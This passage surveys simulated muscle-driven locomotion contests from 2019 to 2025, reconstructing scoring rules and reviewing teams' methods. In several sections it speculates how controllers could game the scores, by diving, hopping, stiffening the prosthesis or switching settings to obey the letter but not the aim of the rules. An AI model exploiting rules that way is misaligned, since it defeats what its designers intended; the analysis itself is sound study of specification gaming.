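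Kolesnikov and Khrulkov rewarded knee bending to encourage a human-like gait. Akimov (2019), in *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation*, tried the same but dropped the bonus, because a large one soon made the body walk with permanently bent knees and a small one had no effect.

### Learning to move and learning to stop

Standing still was again a problem, even in training. Akimov's first controllers did not move, so he rewarded the speed of the pelvis in any direction. A critic usually predicts the total of all the reward terms, but Akimov's predicted each of seven terms separately, including effort, crossed legs and speed, and these predictions were added up only to choose an action.

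To test the change, Akimov trained a second controller with an ordinary critic on the same rewards. For the first 30 hours it stood with minimal effort and tapped the ground with its right foot. It then learned to walk and levelled off at about 140 points, compared with 160 for the controller with the separate predictions, which moved from the beginning. The test suggests that when a critic predicts only the total reward, the immediate saving in effort can obscure the value of movement. However, Akimov reports no repeated runs, and reinforcement learning results can vary greatly between runs.

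Stopping at the goal was even harder. Akimov's controller learned to follow the Round 1 fields in 46 hours, but needed another 160 hours in Round 2 to learn to stand reliably at the centre of the field. It had learned to approach the goal but had never received a reward for staying there. Kolesnikov and Khrulkov shortened the search by adding a training reward that grew as the body neared the goal.

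The entrant who finished sixth never solved the problem. *NeurIPS Learn to Move Competition* attributes this to the difficulty of describing the velocity field to the network and of rewarding both moving and stopping in one function. In other experiments it reports, using one network to control a single leg, and running it once for each leg, produced interesting knee bending but poor performance. Adding mirrored copies of past steps to the training data, which had helped reason8 so much in 2017, made learning fail completely.

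The entrant thought mirroring failed because a body has to move asymmetrically within each stride to go forwards. That does not fit the 2017 result, in which the mirrored steps were just as asymmetric and the body ran further with them. Mirroring may have failed because of how this entrant combined it with a different algorithm and a three-dimensional body, where a mirrored step must also reverse every sideways quantity, but the entrant's account doesn't include enough to be sure.

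According to Song and colleagues, only the three best teams completed the task. The scores therefore measured whether a controller could do it at all, whereas in 2018 a few points of velocity error separated many competent entries. The sixth-placed entrant also noticed that scores were much more spread out than in earlier years, and that fine adjustments hardly mattered compared with changing the approach.

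### A prize nobody won

The organisers had hoped for more than reinforcement learning. They offered a prize for the highest score, one for a new machine learning method and one for a new biomechanical solution, in what they called the neuromechanics track. To encourage such work, they supplied recordings of people walking and running, and a planar walking controller built from simulated reflexes. Song also opened a forum thread inviting gait specialists and machine learning experts to form teams, but nobody replied.

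The winning entry also took the machine learning prize, and the papers from the second- and third-placed teams were the other finalists. The organisers selected no winner for the neuromechanics track, and AIcrowd's page does not explain why. The most likely reason is a shortage of candidates. Song and colleagues count five submitted papers, so at most two came from teams other than the three finalists, and none of the top three teams had used the recordings or built knowledge of human motor control into its controller.

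## MyoChallenge 2023: chasing an opponent with an 80-muscle leg model

Muscle-driven contests returned to NeurIPS in 2022 with a simulated hand, and to legs a year later. The MyoSuite team, researchers from several universities, now ran them. The organisers included Seungmoon Song, who had answered most entrants' questions in 2019. The new leg track replaced target speeds with a game of tag, in which an entry scored by catching its opponent or by not being caught.

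### From a hand to a pair of legs

In 2022 entrants had to turn a die in the palm to a given orientation, or make two balls circle each other without dropping them. *MyoChallenge 2022* gives difficulty as one reason for choosing the hand. The hand had 39 muscles and 23 degrees of freedom, and some finger muscles cross four joints. The legs in the earlier contests had at most 22 muscles and 8 degrees of freedom.

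The organisers judged entries by success rate and by how little muscle activation they used. The first phase varied the tasks little, and the best controllers nearly solved the ball task. The second phase varied the objects' size, weight and friction, and success fell sharply. On the ball task, the winning team's success rate fell from 100 to 55 per cent and the runner-up's from 98 to 41. The organisers concluded that controllers still generalised poorly, and said they would next pursue agility as well as skill.

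The 2023 contest kept the object-handling track, now with a whole arm of 63 muscles, and added a leg track. The leg model had 80 muscles, about twice as many as the 2022 hand.

### Forty muscles in each leg

The leg model, MyoLeg, closely follows a gait model that Apoorva Rajagopal and colleagues had built in OpenSim. MyoSuite's *Models and Tasks* lists 40 muscle entries for each leg, compared with 11 in the 2019 body. Some entries are strands of the same muscle. The gluteus maximus, the largest muscle of the buttock, is divided into upper, middle and lower strands, and the adductor magnus of the inner thigh into four. The 40 entries represent 29 anatomical muscles. Neighbouring strands can pull in slightly different directions, so dividing a muscle gives a controller more and finer choices.

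Several of the added muscles allow movements that the 2019 body could not make. They include muscles that bend and straighten the toes, muscles that tilt the foot inwards and outwards, and the piriformis, which helps to twist the thigh outwards. The 2019 body could not twist its legs to turn, which matters in tag because the body has to turn often.

Published sources give different numbers of degrees of freedom for the model. NeurIPS's *MyoChallenge 2023* (2023), the abstract of the competition proposal, gives 16. MyoSuite's documentation and *SAR* (2023), a paper on learning groups of muscles that work together, give 20. Wang and colleagues give 28. The figure of 20 is the easiest to reconstruct. Each leg has five joints but seven movements, because the hip can bend, swing sideways and twist. Two legs make 14, and the pelvis adds six because it can move and rotate freely in space. The figure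 of 28 probably includes extra coordinates that MuJoCo needs to describe a knee whose bones slide as it bends, since Wang and colleagues follow MuJoCo's way of counting joints. The figure of 16 may describe an earlier version of the model.

With either figure, the model has more muscles per movement than the 2019 body. It has 80 muscles for 14 leg movements, or nearly six per movement, while the 2019 body had 22 for eight, or fewer than three. This makes trial-and-error learning harder, because with more muscles around each joint, more of their random signals cancel out. Even a controller that could only switch muscles on or off, as some did in 2017, would have to choose among about 10²⁴ combinations at each moment.

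Entrants did not necessarily have to start from scratch. MyoSuite includes a walking task in which the same legs must reach a target velocity "while periodically moving your hip joints", on flat or uneven ground. The training reward for that task already includes one feature of human gait. According to Wang and colleagues, MyoSuite also offers two controllers that make the legs walk. One uses simulated reflexes, and the other uses DEP-RL, an exploration method that had helped the runner-up in the 2022 ball task.

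### The game

The organisers based the task on World Chase Tag, a competitive form of tag in which a chaser has 20 seconds to touch an evader inside a square arena full of obstacles. In the simulated version, according to MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge'23* (2023), the leg model had to "chase or evade an opponent in a 12 x 12-meter arena". In University of Twente's *UT researchers seek the digital brain that plays the best game*, Massimo Sartori, one of the organisers, said the "fastest player wins" and described the difficulty as making the model walk and turn without falling over.

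The first phase ran from 13 July to 4 October and required little generalisation. It served as a qualifier for the second, which ran from 5 October to 6 November and tested whether controllers worked under varied conditions. In both phases, teams could submit up to five solutions a day, and a leaderboard ranked them automatically.

### What the leaderboard measured

The leg-track leaderboard lists a time, a score and points for each entry without defining them, but the published figures fit a simple rule almost exactly.

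In the first phase, each team's score equals one minus its average time divided by 20:

score = 1 − time / 20

The top three teams' published scores match 1 − t/20 to five decimal places, where t is a team's average time in seconds. GaitNet, the winning team, averaged 3.20980 seconds and scored 0.83951. The time limit was therefore 20 seconds, as in the real sport, and a quick catch earned more than a slow one. Points are the fraction of trials won. GaitNet's 0.97959 is 48 wins out of 49, and the other two teams' points are also whole numbers of 49ths.

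The first-phase formula fails in the second phase, where an evader should last as long as possible. The figures fit if a chase still earned 1 − time/20 and an evasion earned time/20. In an evasion, the score and the time divided by 20 are then equal, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the chases:

score − time / 20 = p · (1 − c / 10)

p is the share of trials that were chases, and c is their average length in seconds. The left side is lowest, at −p, when every chase lasts the full 20 seconds. For the third-placed team, CarbonSiliconAI, the left side is 0.17307 − 0.67812 = −0.50505, which is −50/99. Second-phase points are multiples of 1/99, so the trials were almost certainly 50 chases and 49 evasions. Knowing this split also makes it possible to separate each team's chase and evasion results.

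| Team | Phase | Trials won | Average chase | Average evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitNet | 1 | 48 of 49 | 3.2 s | none |
| MSKBioDyn | 1 | 30 of 49 | 10.2 s | none |
| Lattice | 1 | 24 of 49 | 12.6 s | none |
| GaitNet | 2 | 63 of 99 | 7.8 s | 14.4 s |
| MSKBioDyn | 2 | 20 of 99 | 16.3 s | 5.8 s |
| CarbonSiliconAI | 2 | 9 of 99 | 20.0 s | 7.0 s |

The wins and first-phase times come from the leaderboard, and the second-phase times from the reconstruction.

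A failed chase probably counted as the full 20 seconds, even if the body fell early. Under the 2024 object-handling rules in MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2024 Documentations*, failed attempts also count as the full length. Otherwise, CarbonSiliconAI's body must have stayed up throughout all 50 chases without ever catching an opponent.

The order of the ranking criteria is less certain than the formulas. Points, score and time all rank the top three teams the same way in both phases, so the standings do not show which criterion came first or how the organisers would have broken a tie. Time is a poor guide to performance in the second phase because the leaderboard marks lower times as better, but a long evasion is a success. GaitNet and MSKBioDyn had nearly equal average times, 11.07 and 11.09 seconds, although GaitNet won three times as often.

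The leaderboards for handling objects list effort, but those for legs do not. Effort cannot have been part of the leg-track score, because time alone fully accounts for that score, though at most it could have broken ties.

### The leading entries

The team GaitNet won both phases of the leg track. In the object-handling track, it placed first in the first phase and second in the second. The team shares its name with Generative GaitNet, a 2022 system for generating muscle-driven gaits. That system's first author, Jungnam Park, later co-authored the organisers' joint paper with the leading teams. The team therefore probably had experience simulating gait, though its entry may not have used the earlier system.

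MSKBioDyn, a biomechanics laboratory at the Korean university KAIST, came second in both phases. Lattice, which placed third in the first phase of the leg track, won the object-handling track. In the University of Twente's *MyoChallenge Podcast*, team member Alberto Chiappa describes the reinforcement learning and curriculum learning Lattice used for object handling, but not its leg controller. The leaderboard lists no baseline, so the entries can only be judged against one another.

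The first-phase times suggest that the teams differed more in reliability than in speed. Assuming failed chases counted as 20 seconds, GaitNet's successful catches took 2.9 seconds on average, MSKBioDyn's 4.0 and Lattice's 4.9. In 49 trials, GaitNet failed once, MSKBioDyn 19 times and Lattice 25 times, and each failure added about 0.4 seconds to a team's average.

These times do not show how fast the bodies moved, or whether they used a human-like stride rather than the crab walk or backward walk of 2018. In 2.9 seconds, a body covers 3.6 metres walking at 1.25 metres per second and 13 metres at the 2017 winner's average speed. GaitNet's body may have sprinted, or walked a short distance to an opponent that started nearby or came towards it.

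Every team that appears in both phases did worse in the second. The added evasion trials were not the only cause, because chases also took longer, with GaitNet's average rising from 3.2 to 7.8 seconds and MSKBioDyn's from 10.2 to 16.3. Either the organisers made the chases harder, for example by changing the opponent's behaviour, the starting positions or the ground, or controllers became worse at chasing when they also had to evade.

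GaitNet still won at least 31 of its 50 chases, because 20 failures would have taken more time than all its chases together. All nine of CarbonSiliconAI's wins came as an evader. The 40 evasions it lost lasted about four seconds on average, so it either fell early or could not get away.

With 99 trials, small differences in score could be due to chance. A controller that wins 64 per cent of the time in the long run will typically score within about five percentage points of that. GaitNet's 43-point lead is far too large to be chance. MSKBioDyn and Lattice were six wins out of 49 apart in the first phase, which could easily be luck unless both met exactly the same opponents. In the final phase, teams could submit five times a day for 33 days, up to 165 attempts and far more than the 2017 Play-off had allowed. If the trials differed between submissions and the leaderboard kept the best score,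 a team that submitted often could have gained several points without improving its controller.

### Shortcuts the game might allow

There are some obvious ways to win a game of tag without moving well. MyoSuite's competition page lists wins and times but not movements, so the exploits discussed below are inferred from the incentives, not taken from reports.

A chaser could wait for the opponent to come within reach, but how often that happens depends on the opponent's behaviour. Waiting also lowers the score, since a catch after three seconds earns 0.85 and one after 15 seconds earns 0.25.

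An evader loses nothing by standing still until the opponent approaches. CarbonSiliconAI's result shows that a controller could win some evasions without being able to catch anyone, but it doesn't show whether the body stood still, wandered or ran.

A chaser could also dive at the opponent. If the trial ended at the moment of contact, falling straight afterwards would not lower the score, much as falling at the end of a run did not in 2017. Suppose that a steady approach always catches the opponent in 3 seconds and a dive saves half a second. The dive raises the score from 0.85 to 0.875 when it succeeds and earns nothing when it misses, so it has to succeed more than 97 per cent of the time to beat the steady approach on average. A dive is more attractive for a body that is too slow to catch the opponent otherwise, because even one success in ten would raise its average score.

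Whether this is specification gaming is debatable. People playing tag also lunge and sometimes fall. A dive would be a simulator exploit only if it relied on faulty physics.

The evidence for rule changes is also limited. The figures show that the second phase added evasion and roughly doubled the number of trials. The organisers had said from the start that the challenge would shift towards generalisation, so neither change implies they were closing a loophole.

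### What a win rewards

The competitions from 2017 to 2019 scored the model on how far it travelled or how closely it kept to a commanded velocity. In a chase, points depend only on whether the model catches the opponent, and the time-based score adds only how quickly it does so.

Standing still, which earned most of the available points in 2018, is therefore worth much less. In the first phase of 2023, a motionless body would have earned nothing unless the opponent came to it. Falling is again heavily penalized, since a chaser that falls before the catch loses the trial, whether it falls on the first step or within arm's reach of the opponent.

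The official score is a poor training reward because it gives no partial credit, and an untrained body will almost never catch the opponent. Entrants in the 2022 hand contest had already had to solve this problem. One team in the die task added rewards for touching the die, turning it and moving it towards the target. The winners of the ball task first taught their controller to hold the balls still at several points along the path, then to follow targets that moved faster and faster. A similar progression for tag would begin with a stationary opponent a step away.

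Scoring by success rate can also encourage a team to abandon the hardest cases. In the second phase of the 2022 challenge, the team PKU-MARL gave up on large rotations of the die and concentrated on those within 90 degrees. It succeeded in 11 per cent of trials and shared first place. This was sensible under the scoring rule, but it did not produce the general controller the organisers had wanted. In tag, a team could similarly neglect chasing or evading, but it would then score very little in half the trials.

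The rule also puts almost no constraint on gait. A chaser may run, hop or move sideways, and can change speed within each stride without losing points. This suits human movement better than the 2018 score did, but nothing in the published score favours moving like a human. A chaser could tense every muscle throughout a chase and lose no points, which the 2019 score would have penalised heavily.

Following an opponent requires turning and changing speed, which should still penalise fragile gaits, as the changing commands did in 2018. A strange but stable gait would not be penalised, and an agent that walked backward would win if it reached the opponent first. In 2024 the organisers ranked leg entries by average distance and used muscle activation only as the last of three tie-breakers.

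## MyoChallenge 2024: crossing rough ground with a powered prosthesis

In 2024 the simulated body wore an artificial leg, as it had in 2018, but this one had motors in its knee and ankle. Entrants had to make the body walk as far as possible along a 100-metre track that became harder with distance.

In the organisers' paper, *MyoChallenge 2024*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that people with powered prostheses learn to walk on new ground far better than current AI systems do. According to the poster by Wang and colleagues, the contest also had a practical motive, because testing prostheses on people is slow and expensive and the existing musculoskeletal models offered little support for attaching a machine to the body. In the other track, a muscle-driven arm passed an object to a prosthetic hand.

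### A body with 54 muscles and two motors

The organisers made the new body by amputating one leg of the MyoLeg model above the knee, which left 54 of its 80 muscles. If the intact leg kept all 40 of its muscles, the amputated side had 14, which could move the thigh but nothing below it. In their slides, Wang and colleagues count 15 degrees of freedom in the biological part and four in the prosthesis, which had one motor at the knee and one at the ankle.

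The prosthesis was a simulated copy of the Open Source Leg, a research device from the Neurobionics Lab. The project's summary, *An Open-Source Robotic Leg Platform*, describes a modular leg whose knee and ankle share the same design. Three people with above-knee amputations walked a test circuit with the physical leg in a hospital.

Entrants' controllers set the excitations of the 54 muscles but could not command the motors directly. According to MyoSuite's documentation, the controllers received 375 numbers at each step, 216 of which gave the activation, length, speed and force of each muscle. The rest described the body's posture and movement, the load on the intact foot, the type of terrain, and the height of the ground at 100 points around the body.

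The list's only information about the prosthesis was the force between the stump and the socket that holds it, given as three numbers. MyoSuite left out the prosthesis's angles, speeds and torques for realism, since a person also feels a prosthesis mainly through the socket.

While the prosthesis swings forward, the socket force depends mostly on the leg's weight and acceleration, so a single reading doesn't reliably show whether the knee has bent enough for the foot to clear a stair. A controller that received several past observations at once, as some did in 2019, could estimate the knee's position better.

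By default, the software also converted each muscle command x into an excitation:

excitation = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 · (x − 0.5)))

A command of 1 becomes an excitation of 0.92, and a command of 0 becomes 0.08, so an untrained network whose outputs are near zero leaves the muscles almost relaxed. The excitation stays between 0 and 1 for any command, which rules out the excitations above full strength that one entrant had discovered by accident in 2018. Entrants who did not use machine learning could switch off the conversion and set excitations from 0 to 1 directly.

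### What the prosthesis does during a stride

A finite-state machine ran the two motors. This kind of controller is always in one of a few states, each with its own instructions, and moves to the next state when a measurement crosses a threshold. The contest's controller had four states, two for when the foot is on the ground (stance) and two for when it is in the air (swing). It changed state based on the load on the leg and the angle and speed of the knee and ankle.

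| State | Begins when | Knee | Ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stance | The foot takes the body's weight | Stays nearly straight | Gives way as the body rolls over the foot |
| Late stance | The ankle has bent far enough | Stays nearly straight | Pushes the toes down |
| Early swing | The load drops | Bends to lift the foot | Lifts the toes |
| Late swing | The knee has bent far enough | Straightens for landing | Holds the foot ready |

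Within each state, the motors imitate springs. This is called impedance control, and its usual form is

torque = k · (θ_target − θ) − b · ω

where θ is the joint's angle, ω is its speed, k is the stiffness of the imitated spring and b is the damping, which resists fast movement. The joint does not follow a fixed path. It is drawn towards a target angle and gives way if the ground or the body pushes hard enough.

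An ordinary spring can only return energy stored in it, but the state machine adds energy by changing the ankle's target angle mid-stride. In a hypothetical example, the ankle has a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, and the body's weight has bent it 10 degrees from its target, so the imitated spring holds about 3 joules. In late stance, the machine moves the target until it is 30 degrees from the ankle's position. The spring now holds about 27 joules, and the motor has to supply the extra 24 as the foot pushes off. The unpowered leg of 2018 could not add energy in this way.

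The timing of the switches matters as much as the stiffness. If the foot meets a stair while the knee is still straightening, the load rises, the controller switches to early stance, and the motor has to straighten a bent knee under the full weight of the body. With too little stiffness the knee collapses, and with too much it may throw the body backwards off the stair. Settings chosen for level ground can therefore fail on other terrain.

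### What entrants could change

MyoSuite supplied default settings from an existing controller for entrants to change. They could choose the stiffness, damping and target angle of both joints in each of the four states, 24 numbers in all. Each state could also have up to five thresholds, bringing the total to 44 settings, though the machine did not use all of them.

An entrant could load four sets of these values, up to 176 settings in all, and switch between them during an attempt. The natural choice was one set for each of the four terrain types, since the observation included a code for the terrain. Entrants could tune the prosthesis in a separate search or let the learning algorithm decide when to switch sets.

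The switching also weakened the rule against controlling the motors directly. The documentation let entrants switch sets freely, and a new set took effect at the next time step. A controller could load one set that always bends the knee and another that always straightens it, and alternate between them several times within a stride. This would give it crude direct control of the leg, though without access to the knee's angle. This tactic would follow the rules as written but undercut the organisers' aim of having the body adapt to a leg with its own controller.

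### The track

The first 20 metres of the track were flat, and the other 80 became steadily harder. The simulator had four types of ground: flat, hilly, rough and stairs. Entrants could practise on a completely flat 100-metre track and on a random version of the full one. MyoSuite said the official test would resemble the random version, though the range of conditions might differ. The competition's announcement page, MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge 24* (2024), instead describes an "oval running loop" with obstacles, which may have been an earlier plan.

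The organisers released the models in July and accepted scored submissions from September until the extended deadline of 17 November. An entry had to walk at least 20 metres without falling to be ranked. The flat stretch was also 20 metres long, so a controller that could walk only on level ground might still have qualified.

Distance was averaged over several attempts. Because a body could trip at any moment, this rewarded reliability far more than speed, which had decided the 2017 contest. A body with a 2 per cent chance of falling in each metre would cover about 43 of the 100 metres on average. Halving that chance would raise the average to about 63 metres. Walking twice as fast would add nothing, provided that the body already had enough time to reach the end.

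### Distance first, effort afterwards

According to MyoSuite, entries were ranked by average distance, then average time, then "pain", then total muscle activation, with each criterion used only to break ties on the earlier ones. Pain was the average torque pushing the joints of the biological legs past their normal range, similar to the 2017 ligament penalty. The slides by Wang and colleagues give a shorter order of distance, then muscular effort.

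The difference matters only for entries that tie, and very few could have tied, because two average distances measured in fractions of a metre are almost never equal unless both bodies reach the end of the track in every attempt. Under the four-step order, two such entries would also have to match in average time before pain or activation counted, which is just as unlikely. Under the two-step order, effort would separate them.

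Consider three invented entries. A walks 61 metres on average with its muscles at 40 per cent activation, B walks 60 metres at 10 per cent, and C shuffles along for 25 metres at 4 per cent. The alternative to a strict order is a weighted sum:

score = distance − w · activation

where activation is the average fraction, from 0 to 1, and w sets how many metres full activation costs.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
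|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 61 | 60 | 25 | A |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 25.0 | A |
| Weighted sum, w = 10 | 57 | 59 | 24.6 | B |
| Weighted sum, w = 600 | −179 | 0 | 1 | C |

A wins under the strict order, although it works its muscles four times as hard as B to go one metre farther. B wins under a weighted sum once w passes about 3.3. If w is extremely large, the entry that hardly walks wins.

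The earlier scores weighed effort differently. In the same example, A's lead of one metre is 1 per cent of the track. Under the 2018 formula, the difference in activation between A and B would have been worth 0.03 per cent of the maximum score, so A would still have won. Under the 2019 formula, it would have been worth 5.5 per cent, so B would have won.

With a strict order, the organisers do not have to decide how many metres a given amount of effort is worth, and there is no reward for standing still to save energy. But tiny differences in distance outweigh huge differences in effort, even when the differences in distance are due to luck. If a body's distance varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 20 metres, its average over 50 attempts has a standard error of nearly 3 metres, so A's lead over B would mean very little. Treating distances within a few metres of each other as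 ties would have given effort more influence.

Total activation would also have been a poor term in a weighted sum, because it grows with every second of walking, so a body that fell early would score well on it. The organisers would have needed to divide it by the distance walked, as researchers do when they compare how much energy different animals spend on moving. It does little harm as a tie-break, because the tied entries have covered the same distance.

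The announcement page offered a separate Physiology Award for the team that performed best on a physiological measure while solving the running task. This keeps the main ranking simple, but gives only the entrants who prefer that prize a reason to limit effort.

### The teams and their methods

Wang and colleagues report that more than 50 teams made over 290 submissions across the two tracks. Participants ranged from independent researchers to high school students. Turnout was much smaller than in any of the OpenSim rounds.

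MSKBioDyn, the KAIST laboratory that had finished second at tag the year before, won the leg track with a controller trained on recordings of 120 people walking. A team from the University of California, San Diego, listed on the poster as LocoUSCD, won the Physiology Award. The split may mean that distance and physiology favoured different entries, but it is weak evidence because organisers often prefer to spread prizes among teams.

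According to the CV of Zuo, a researcher at Tsinghua University, the student award went to the university's LNSGroup team, which came second in the object-handling track. The award was not for a leg-track result.

Wang and colleagues name imitation learning, muscle synergy and model-based reinforcement learning as the techniques behind the competition's best controllers. MSKBioDyn's entry used imitation learning. Wang and colleagues credit the recordings it imitated with removing the need for reward shaping and producing gaits that carried over to unfamiliar terrain. The recordings included stairs and slopes, so part of the test terrain was not wholly new to the controller.

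Muscle synergy means exciting muscles in fixed groups, so that a controller chooses a few numbers instead of dozens. The poster lists it as a lesson of the object-handling track, which was won by Muscles Head, a team from University College London. The team used one group to set the distance between thumb and index finger and another for the distance between palm and fingers. Grouping shrinks the search by ruling out most combinations of muscles, including some that a difficult movement might need. Imitation leaves all the combinations available but rewards a narrower range of movements.

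Model-based reinforcement learning trains a program to predict how the body will respond, as the 2019 winners' method did. LocoUSCD probably used a model-based method. The organisers' abstract does not link techniques to teams, but Nicklas Hansen, a co-author of their paper, had developed a model-based method called TD-MPC at the team's university.

### Ten times the baseline

Wang and colleagues write that, for the competition as a whole, the entrants' methods surpassed the organisers' baseline by a factor of ten. The abstract does not give separate figures for each track.

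Because of the track's length, no entry could average more than 100 metres, so a tenfold improvement in walking distance would require a baseline of 10 metres or less. A baseline that short would have ended on the flat stretch and missed the 20-metre minimum for the ranking. If the organisers' baseline did meet the minimum, no entry could have walked more than five times as far.

The factor by which the best entry improved on the baseline shows little about how well it crossed the stairs. Organisers often publish a baseline that has had little training, and it may well fall after a few steps. A weak baseline makes large factors easy to achieve. In the object-handling track, where the main criterion was the share of successful attempts, an improvement from 3 per cent to 30 would be tenfold and still leave most attempts as failures.

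### Limping, hopping and standing on a stiff leg

The abstract, slides and poster mention no exploits or odd gaits. Wang and colleagues include a video of the winning controller in their slides, but they summarise the entries by method and do not compare left and right steps. The possibilities below follow from the body and the ranking rule.

Some asymmetry in the gait would be normal. The intact leg could vary its push-off at every step with its calf muscles, whereas its settings determined the prosthesis's push-off. People with above-knee amputations usually spend longer on the intact leg for similar reasons. A simulated limp may therefore be more realistic than a perfectly even gait, and the simulation is best compared with people who wear such a leg.

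A body could also avoid using the prosthesis altogether by hopping on its healthy leg, as NNAISENSE's had done in 2018. The 2024 ranking did not penalise this, since it counted only distance unless entries tied. The adjustable settings could even have made hopping easier, because an entrant could set a strongly bent target angle for the knee in every state and the motor would fold the prosthesis out of the way. Rough ground and stairs made hopping risky, though, and each extra fall would make it harder to cover the 100 metres. MSKBioDyn's controller probably did not hop, because it had learned from people walking.

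Turning the prosthesis into a peg leg might have been more attractive. With high stiffness and a straight target angle in every state, the knee would hardly bend, so the leg would behave predictably, which helps a controller that cannot observe it. The body would then have to raise its hip or swing the leg outwards to clear the ground, as many people with a stiff knee do. Such a gait uses the prosthesis for support but makes little use of its motors, and it would probably fail on stairs.

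The opposite strategy would rely on the motors too much. Neither tie-break counted the motors' energy, so a very stiff ankle with a distant target angle could push the body forward without lowering the score. MyoSuite's documentation lists no limits for the settings, although the software may have limited the motors' torque. A real prosthesis has limited battery energy and torque, and heavy loads hurt the wearer's stump. The pain measure covered torques at the biological joints but not pressure in the socket, so it would have missed that discomfort.

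The organisers could have detected most of these strategies from quantities the simulator already produced. In an even walk, each leg carries about half of the body's weight on average, or some 370 newtons for a 75-kilogram person. If an entry hopped on the intact leg, the prosthesis would carry almost no weight, which would be clear from the socket force. Publishing the average socket force beside the distance would have shown how much each entry used the prosthesis.

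## MyoChallenge 2025: taking a soccer penalty kick

In 2025 the simulated body had to walk up to a ball and kick it into a goal, which a moving goalkeeper defended in the later phase. In a separate track, an arm and trunk returned table tennis balls. Wang and colleagues, who organised the contest, report 69 teams and 562 submissions across both tracks. Most of these were probably in table tennis, where at least eleven teams beat the organisers' baseline in the first phase. Two teams appear in the soccer results, and only one of them scored any goals.

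Entries ran on EvalAI, an online platform that grades contest submissions, from 21 July to 8 November. The contest's home page, MyoChallenge (2025), listed a planned end date of 31 October and a limit of five submissions a day per participant.

### Legs, a trunk and no arms

The body combined MyoLeg, the 80-muscle leg model from 2023, with a 210-muscle trunk. The spine could bend, so a controller also had to stop the body from folding at the waist. Even if each muscle could only be on or off, there would be about 10⁸⁷ combinations, compared with 10²⁴ for the legs alone. The organisers left out the arms to limit the number of muscles, although people use their arms to balance the swing of a kick.

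The controller received 418 numbers at each step, according to Wang and colleagues. Of these, 290 gave the muscles' activations and 92 gave the joints' angles and speeds. Another 19 described the toes and the body as a whole, 15 gave the positions of the ball and the four corners of the goal, and two gave the goalkeeper's position.

Entrants probably did not have those last two numbers, the goalkeeper's position. MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2025 Documentations* lists everything except that position, and the winning team blamed the missing goalkeeper information for some of its failures. The organisers may have added the position late, or their paper may describe a different version of the software. Without the position, a controller cannot deliberately aim away from the goalkeeper.

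### The goalkeeper

The goalkeeper was a figure built from simple shapes that never left the goal line. At the start of each attempt the software chose one of three behaviours for it: standing still at a random place, moving randomly along the line, or following the ball. Wang and colleagues give these settings for the contest's phases, the last of them hidden from entrants:

| Setting | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Hidden evaluation |
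|---|---|---|---|
| Body's start, metres farther back | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Body's start, metres to either side | 0 | up to 1 | up to 2.5 |
| Random change to starting joint angles | none | up to 0.02 | up to 0.03 |
| Goalkeeper stands still | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Goalkeeper moves randomly | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Goalkeeper follows the ball | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| Goalkeeper's speed, metres per second | none | 1 to 5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
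| Time limit | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |

The ball was always in the same place, and the body always started behind it, facing the goal. MyoSuite's documentation gives different starting ranges, with random positions already in Phase 1, so the organisers may have changed the ranges.

If the organisers' table is right, every Phase 1 attempt began identically, except perhaps for the goalkeeper's place on the line. A controller that always responds the same way to the same observation would then repeat the same kick and score nearly every time or never. The final results in that phase were 100 per cent for one team and 0 for the other. A perfect score in Phase 1 therefore shows that a controller had learned one good kick, but it is little evidence of whether the controller could cope with a different starting position.

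A goalkeeper that follows the ball is much harder to beat than one that stands still. The simulated goal had the regulation width of 7.32 metres, so a ball kicked towards a post from the regulation 11 metres moves about one metre sideways for every three metres forward. A goalkeeper that starts level with the ball stays in front of it unless the ball moves sideways faster than the goalkeeper does. The ball must therefore travel forward at about 10.5 metres per second to beat a goalkeeper moving at 3.5 metres per second, and at about 16.5 to beat one moving at 5.5. Professional players routinely kick penalties harder than that. A gentle kick would fail against nearly all the goalkeepers that followed the ball, which made up almost half of the hidden evaluation.

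### Goals first, then effort

An attempt succeeded if the whole ball entered the net within the time limit. MyoSuite's documentation lists no other condition, so the body did not have to use its foot or stay upright after the kick.

The organisers ranked teams by the share of attempts that produced a goal. In Phase 2, they re-ranked teams whose success rates were within 10 per cent of each other by muscle effort, placing teams that used less effort higher. In 2024, effort had counted only in exact ties. The wider margin apparently affected the order in the table tennis track, where a team that succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts finished ahead of one that succeeded in 61 per cent but used more than six times the effort.

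A margin of this kind can produce contradictory rankings. Suppose that three teams score 50, 42 and 34 per cent and that the margin is 10 percentage points. If the weakest team uses the least effort and the strongest the most, the 42 per cent team beats the 50 per cent team and loses to the 34 per cent team. But the 50 per cent team beats the 34 per cent team, because their scores are too far apart for effort to count. The organisers would have needed a further rule to order all three. The problem did not arise in the soccer track, which had only one team to rank in Phase 2.

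### One team scored

Servette MyoClub, a team from the Swiss university EPFL, won both phases. Ligament Legends came second in Phase 1 without scoring a goal. Teams needed more than 10 per cent in Phase 1 to advance, so Servette MyoClub entered Phase 2 alone.

| Phase | Team | Goals, share of attempts | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Servette MyoClub | 100% | 0.9265 |
| 1 | Ligament Legends | 0% | 0.2393 |
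| 2 | Servette MyoClub | 32% | 1.3174 |

The effort figures are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues define effort as the average squared activation of all the muscles:

effort = (1/n) · Σ a_i²

Here n is the number of muscles. Activation normally stays between 0 and 1, so effort cannot exceed 1, but the published figure for Phase 2 is 1.3174. Even 0.9265 would mean that almost every muscle was almost fully activated throughout, which is implausible for a controller trained with a penalty on energy use. These numbers probably came from a different formula or scale. The lower figure for Ligament Legends is not evidence of efficiency, because a body that collapses and lies on the ground uses little effort.

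The organisers' paper is also inconsistent about the baseline. It says they provided none for soccer, but credits one team with surpassing "the provided baselines". MyoSuite's documentation mentions baselines for both tracks. Entrants could at least use MyoSuite's existing walking controllers, although these controlled the legs but not the new trunk.

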